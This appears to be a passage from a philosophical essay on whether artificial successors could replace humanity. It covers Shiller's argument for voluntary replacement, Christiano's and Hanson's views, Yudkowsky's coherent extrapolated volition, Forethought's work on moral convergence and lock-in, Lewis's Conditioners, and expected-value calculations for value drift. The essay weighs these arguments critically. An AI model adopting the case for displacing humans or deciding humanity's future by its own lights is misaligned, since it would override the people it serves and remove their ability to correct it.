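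One commenter objected that a simulated civilisation would be a good successor only if its values were somewhat like ours, in which case it would be aligned. The objection has some force, but the likeness required might be very limited. The merged beings in Unfamiliar minds could be kind to strangers and still share almost none of our tastes. Another commenter expected our biological descendants to have values as ridiculous to him as a paperclipper's, and concluded that a paperclipper was not so bad. He shares Hanson's premise that human values will drift, but applies it to the paperclipper, a case Hanson dismisses as unrealistic.

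Christiano guessed that good successors might recover 25 percent of the value otherwise lost by building an unaligned AI, though he said that more thought could move his estimate to 0 or above 90 percent. He still preferred aligned AI because it would let us keep thinking before making an irreversible choice. A newsletter from Forethought distinguishes AIs that follow current moral practice from AIs that philosophise carefully and act on their conclusions. It favours the second kind, partly because AIs might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans.

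### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), arguing that we should bring about our own extinction to make room for better lives. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices, such as cruelty. He reasons that human lives are far from the best possible and resources are finite, so the land and energy that support humans could support better lives instead.

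Shiller connects these claims with the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so by sacrificing comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist. Most people accept that we shouldn't gain a little now by making future generations much worse off. He argues that it is hard to accept this and reject a duty to benefit them because, given the non-identity problem, we can usually choose only between a better-off population and a worse-off one.

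Shiller suggests that humans could be replaced without force or suicide if people had artificial children instead of natural ones, or if each human generation were smaller than the last. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and says a right to reproductive freedom may permit people to keep having natural children.

He answers three objections. If imperfections make lives better, designers could give their creations the most valuable ones, such as a struggle to find love. If medicine could perfect humans, starting from scratch would probably still be easier, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If humans add to the world's diversity, artificial beings could add more, and a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

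Shiller's argument doesn't support handing the world to whatever AI emerges, because he assumes that its designers can choose its traits. His case for extinction also depends on resources being scarce. If the successors can reach other stars, leaving one solar system to humans would take up only a minute share of the resources available to them. The gain from removing humans would then be very small compared with what the successors could achieve anyway.

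We may also lose more than Shiller allows. He compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own sex or race, but Cohen's argument for keeping existing valuable things gives a reason to resist replacement without assuming that humans are superior. *Alignment and Succession*, an online discussion, makes a similar point with an imaginary forest that has no mosquitoes, wolves that never attack people, and trees with natural handholds. Someone could love this forest without wanting it to replace every existing one.

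Artificial successors might reduce one harm of human extinction. If Scheffler is right that many of our activities depend on people carrying on after us, the last human generation could lose interest in much of life. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by giving us a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after we die. This is a reason to create them, but not for humans to disappear, and it applies best to successors enough like us to care about what we leave behind.

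A small number of people now want AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a September 2025 symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor". According to Vox, one speaker wanted AI to remain a tool, and the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

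### Descent, likeness and welfare

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone expected AIs to be conscious, happy and peaceful. Shiller would compare the welfare of the possible populations. Hanson would add that the AIs are our descendants, and that evolution gives us no reason to oppose them for being strange. Someone who believes that resemblance to us is valuable in itself would still think their strangeness made the future worse.

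Software copies of human brains, or emulations, help to separate these views. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if emulations survived and biological humans did not. Someone who cares about likeness would much rather be succeeded by a faithful copy of a human mind than by a contented AI with alien tastes, but someone who cares only about welfare would prefer the AI if the copy were miserable. Hanson considers both emulations and other AIs our descendants, but he says emulations should calm many fears about AI in people who, like him, see them as far more human than other AIs. This suggests that descent is not the only thing that makes a successor easier to accept.

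### What surveys have asked

The available surveys mostly cover human extinction alone. For example, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, good or neither. To find out what most people think about successors, researchers would have to describe a flourishing future without humans and ask how good it would be.

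| Sample | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 185 people** | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| **China, 143 people** | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| **United States, 251 people** | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

In an earlier American study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 143 of 183 people (78 percent) chose "bad" over "not bad" in answer to one question. The average answer was 5.6 on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant "definitely bad".

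These answers don't show how people would judge a peaceful replacement. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, although on average they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad was the loss of all human progress, which might not happen if successors continued it. A survey of philosophers announced in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* is more relevant because it covers replacement by a new species of humans.

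Other surveys cover how we should treat artificial minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 67.9 percent of respondents agreed that if a language model became able to suffer, we must make sure not to cause it unnecessary suffering. A smaller majority, 50.4 percent, agreed that we must respect its personhood. Christiano's distinction implies that a person could agree with both statements and still refuse to let the model decide what happens to the rest of the universe.

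## Whether it matters how values changed

Carlsmith and Hanson disagree about how much of past moral change came from reasoning. If the cause of a change matters, a future with values far from ours might worry us less than one with values closer to ours, provided that people came to the more distant values in a better way.

### Three routes to the same households

A population's values could change in at least three ways. In the first, people argue and learn. A few hundred families try living in groups of forty and publish honest accounts that include their failures. Couples visit, dispute the results, and over two centuries mostly decide to join. In the second, large households raise more children than couples do, and the couples' villages slowly empty without anyone changing their mind. In the third, one generation of planners decides that large households would be easier to govern, and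 alters its children's genes and schooling so that they will be glad to live in such households.

Suppose that by the time Ilo is born the three societies match in every detail, and a fire has destroyed the records, so nobody knows how the households began. Ilo's suppers are then equally happy in all three, so a hedonist has to value the suppers equally. So does anyone who thinks the value of a society depends only on what happens in it at the time.

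However, the value of some goods seems to depend on their history. A forgery may match a painting in every brush stroke and still be worth less. Someone could similarly hold that a way of life is an achievement if people worked it out for themselves, but not if planners installed it. But the achievement belongs to the people who worked it out. In all three cases Ilo was born long afterwards and grew up taking the noise for granted, so she did no more to choose her values in the first society than in the third. It would matter to her if the planners had left her unable to change her mind, but then the three societies would not be identical.

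The way values change can also be terrible in itself. The last couples in the emptying villages may have died poor and lonely. On the total view, their misery lowers the value of the whole history, but it doesn't make Ilo's life any worse.

### The route as evidence

How values changed matters more when we don't know how good the result is. Suppose that, before learning how the change happened, we think life in the households has a 30 percent chance of being better than the life it replaced and a 70 percent chance of being worse. The first two columns of figures below are invented, and Bayes' theorem gives the third.

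| Route | Chance that people end up in households if these are better | Chance if they are worse | Chance that they are better, given that people ended up in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Argument and learning** | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| **Competition** | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| **Design for approval** | 90% | 90% | 30% |

In the first row, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and 0.18 is 56 percent of the total. Competition gives weaker evidence, because contented parents may raise more children but so may exhausted and obedient ones. The planners could have produced approval whether or not the households were any good, so the inhabitants' gladness leaves us where we started. (If the planners had first studied trial households with an open mind, their choice would be evidence in its own right.)

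How far values move matters as well as how they change. Suppose that each time a society changes its answer to a moral question, it either corrects a mistake or makes a new one, and that the chance of a correction is *p*. After *n* changes, the expected number of corrections minus new mistakes is n(2p − 1). If *p* is 0.8, five changes give an expected net gain of 3 and fifty give 30. If *p* is 0.4, five changes give an expected net loss of 1 and fifty a loss of 10. Whether we should expect change to help therefore depends on how values change, and the expected gain or loss grows with the number of changes.

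### Coherent extrapolated volition

People can also argue badly. They may follow a gifted speaker or never hear the best objection, so we need a way to tell whether a change in values has reflective endorsement, meaning approval that would survive full information and careful thought. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a procedure that could serve as such a test. He intended it as the first task for a superintelligent AI and presented it as work in progress.

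Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together". It covers only matters on which our extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly all humans might want not to be turned into paperclips.

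Yudkowsky names three things that make a person's volition harder to act on, and all of them could apply to Nora's view of the households. Her volition has "spread" if nobody can predict what she would want after learning more. It has "muddle" if she would long for privacy once she had company and for company once she had privacy. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain her extrapolated wish to her as she is now, and is different from value distance. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need years of education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

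A series of changes passes this test only if the first generation would approve of the whole series after learning and reflecting. It is not enough for each generation in turn to approve, as in the society that began by removing jealousy.

This differs from letting the first generation forbid whatever shocks it. Yudkowsky asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. He thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that horrifies us. So we can't tell from our present horror at Changed people whether we would endorse that horror on reflection.

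**Where reflection ends may depend on where it starts.** Suppose people who give privacy more than half the weight seek out quiet, come to like it better, and raise privacy's weight by 0.02 a year, while people who give it less than half seek out company and lower its weight by the same amount. Nora starts at 0.51 and her sister at 0.49. After ten years they are at 0.71 and 0.29, and neither has made a factual mistake or has any regrets.

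Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He doesn't mind this as long as we end up somewhere nice to live, but people at different endpoints may disagree about what is nice. His requirement of agreement is a better reply. Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait. He also suggests that we should treat a strange wish of our remote future selves more as a warning than as an instruction. If they would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, we should stop people destroying all the cheesecakes, but we needn't fill our lives with them. On this approach, Goals without experience would probably fail the test, and the test might not settle Changed people.

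**Choosing a procedure already expresses values.** Somebody has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky starts with the humans alive today and would let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, though he admits that leaving the decision to them is itself a decision. Starting with everyone who has ever lived, or with all mammals, might give a different result. Infants are a hard case even among living humans, because the plan for them to become ordinary adults is in their genes and their parents' minds but not yet in their own. An AI that extrapolated only an infant's own wishes might turn the infant into something no parent would recognise.

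His remedy is to start with a procedure that can replace itself and to avoid irreversible steps. If everyone's extrapolated wishes together determined the rules, the rules could later be changed to let each person live by his or her own wishes. The reverse change would be impossible, because no individual would have the power to change the rules for all. This protects people from many of the programmers' mistakes, but any proposal to replace the first procedure would still be judged under that procedure, so a bias in it could last.

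The objection is consistent with some procedures being more reliable than others. Anyone would trust an opinion formed over a year of visits and arguments more than one formed during a night of drinking. If solitary study, public debate and a long trial each led people to approve of the households, their approval would be much better evidence than if only one of these did.

### Whether people will converge on the good

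Yudkowsky's proposal does little unless people's extrapolated wishes agree. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine how likely agreement is. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and want to promote it. Many readers of their drafts thought they would, and some expected that even a global dictator would eventually work out what was good and bring it about.

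Moorhouse and MacAskill think this unlikely. People now agree that health and wealth are valuable, but they may stop agreeing once everyone has plenty of both. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation while the United States government was pressing it to do so, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also have not reflected for long, and their views may move much further apart as they continue, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

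The Forethought essay then considers different views about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange. They might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they suspected it would make demands on them. If what is good depends on each person's reflective preferences, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions after reflection. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which experience is best, as Carlsmith also noted. People would also have to agree on how to reflect, for example how far to trust intuitions over simple theories.

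Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common expectation that humans will converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, because they think shared human preferences are too weak to bring this about. They think it more likely that either hardly anyone converges or something leads very different minds to the same view, such as strong arguments or the nature of good experiences. If they are right, knowing that our successors are human gives us little evidence about whether they will find out what is good.

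They are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Such a compromise requires at least some people with power to care about what is good. It could fail if very few people hold power, or if some groups extort concessions by threatening to create what others most hate. Because of these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, from less than 1 percent of what it might be to 5 to 10 percent.

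### C. S. Lewis on making posterity

The third route, in which planners make their successors approve, is the subject of *The Abolition of Man* (1943), three lectures by the writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis (no relation of David Lewis's theory of value). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument.
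2. Each generation has power over its successors, and it limits its predecessors' power when it rejects tradition.
3. If one generation learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases, all later generations will be weaker, however good their machines are.
4. The few who do this, whom he calls the Conditioners, will decide what kind of conscience people are to have. They can't let conscience guide them, because it is one of the things they have to choose.
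5. So they will act on whichever of their impulses happen to be strongest, and these come from causes such as heredity, digestion and the weather.

Lewis concludes that our final conquest of nature would be nature's conquest of us. Earlier teachers also tried to mould children, but they accepted the moral rules they taught, like old birds teaching young birds to fly.

Lewis doesn't oppose all moral change. A great poet may alter a language in ways that suit its spirit, while an outsider might reform its spelling just to save businesses money. People who came to the households because they already loved fairness and affection would be like the poet, and the planners who wanted obedient citizens would be like the outsider. Lewis also thinks nobody can invent a wholly new value, any more than a new primary colour. That seems too strong if some future beings can have experiences we can't imagine.

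The fourth step is the weakest. A planner who knows that she values honesty because her mother did can go on valuing it, and can let it guide what she teaches, even if she has the power to shape other people's consciences. Lewis's third step doesn't depend on the fourth, though. Even well-meaning planners make mistakes, and if they have made their descendants approve of the result, nobody may be left who can see what went wrong. Lewis also accepts that the descendants might not be unhappy, so their happiness would not reassure him.

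### Lock-in and unguided drift

Lewis's planners would produce lock-in. In the opposite case, nobody chooses the future, and selection or chance determines what people value. The Forethought essay counts both among the things that could prevent a near-best future, even if most people would have agreed on what was good.

Letting values change can be a good alternative to locking them in if argument and learning guide the change, but it is a poor one if the change is random. Suppose that an important moral question has ten possible answers, and only one is right. If each change of mind picks one of the other nine answers at random, a society will hold the right answer about a tenth of the time in the long run. Locking in the present answer is then better in the long run if we are more than 10 percent sure of it. Now suppose that people argue and learn, so that in any century they have a 2 percent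 chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 1 percent chance of abandoning the right one. In the long run they will hold the right answer two thirds of the time, so lock-in is better only if we are more than about 67 percent sure.

Drift can also end in lock-in. If each century brings a 0.1 percent chance that some group fixes its values permanently, the chance of this happening within 100,000 years is about 63 percent. The group's values might have drifted a long way by then, so letting values drift doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to correct them later. The danger may also be closer. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that people will be able to take actions this century that predictably influence the value of the far future.

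### The record of moral change

Past changes in values give some reason to trust future ones. Slavery was once normal and is now illegal almost everywhere, women have gained rights in most countries, and even dictatorships now claim to be democracies. Yudkowsky thinks morality has improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and expects future people to condemn some practice that seems as harmless to us as slavery once seemed to slaveholders.

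Any generation will tend to rank its own values highest, so the causes of these changes are better evidence than their direction. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations that give no reason to expect the changes to continue. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that a different outcome to the Second World War would have stopped. Industrial economies may reward such values, but that reward could vanish when human labour loses its economic value. Or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid war.

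Abolition didn't spread by argument alone, because many countries gave up slavery under British pressure. Freedom was worth no less to the people who gained it this way, which is a good reason to think that the value of a result doesn't depend on how it came about. But how countries came to abolish slavery does affect how strongly their agreement supports the view that abolition is right. Thirty countries that abolished it after separate debates would be much better evidence than thirty of which twenty-nine gave in to the first, since those twenty-nine would add little to the first country's decision.

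A more reliable cause of changes in values is that mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Where this explains a change, the people who knew most about the wrong helped to correct it. But Forethought's essay points out that chickens can't organise. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Future people may also design minds that never complain of servitude. The record therefore supports some trust in changes that the people affected could contest, and much less in changes that silenced them or made them content.

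### A break-even calculation

Suppose a future that preserves present values is worth 1, and a future in which values drift is worth 2 if the drift is progress and 0.1 if it is loss. If the chance of progress is *p*, the expected value of drift is 2*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). This is greater than 1 when *p* is more than 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent.

In general, if preservation is worth K, progress G and loss L, the break-even chance is

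p* = (K − L) / (G − L)

The table changes one number at a time.

| | Preserved | Progress | Loss | Break-even chance of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original case** | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 47% |
| **Present values worse than we think** | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 21% |
| **Present values better than we think** | 1.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 74% |
| **Small progress** | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 82% |
| **Great progress** | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9% |
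| **Mild loss** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| **Total loss** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| **Worse than extinction** | 1 | 2 | −10 | 92% |

Losing everything instead of nine tenths hardly changes the result, since preservation was worth only 1. The size of the possible gain and the possibility of a future worse than extinction matter far more. On a fussy view, present values might achieve so little that progress could be worth 1,000, and the break-even chance would fall below 0.1 percent. But such progress would also be a very narrow target on that view, so *p* might be tiny too. If *p* is 1 percent and loss is worth 0.1, progress has to be worth more than about 90 to justify the gamble.

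With the original numbers, the route could determine the answer, because argument and learning, at 56 percent, is the only one of the three routes to the households with an estimate above 47 percent.

Reversible change is a better bet. Suppose that if drift turns out to be a loss, people have an 80 percent chance of noticing and going back, and that going back leaves them with a future worth 0.95. The loss is then worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78 on average, and the break-even chance of progress falls from 47 to 18 percent. People may also go back by mistake. If they abandon real progress 30 percent of the time, progress is worth about 1.69 on average and the break-even chance rises to 24 percent. Change through competition, with a 35 percent chance of progress, would still be worth the risk.

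These figures hold only if people can still recognise a loss after their values have changed. If the planners made everyone approve of the change, the chance of noticing a loss is zero and the break-even chance returns to 47 percent. To keep its options open, a society could leave some communities living in the old way and let people move between them and the new ones. It would also have to preserve the abilities that the old way requires. Ilo can still fall in love, so she could discover that she wanted a marriage. If the planners had removed that ability, she could read love stories and still find no reason to go back.
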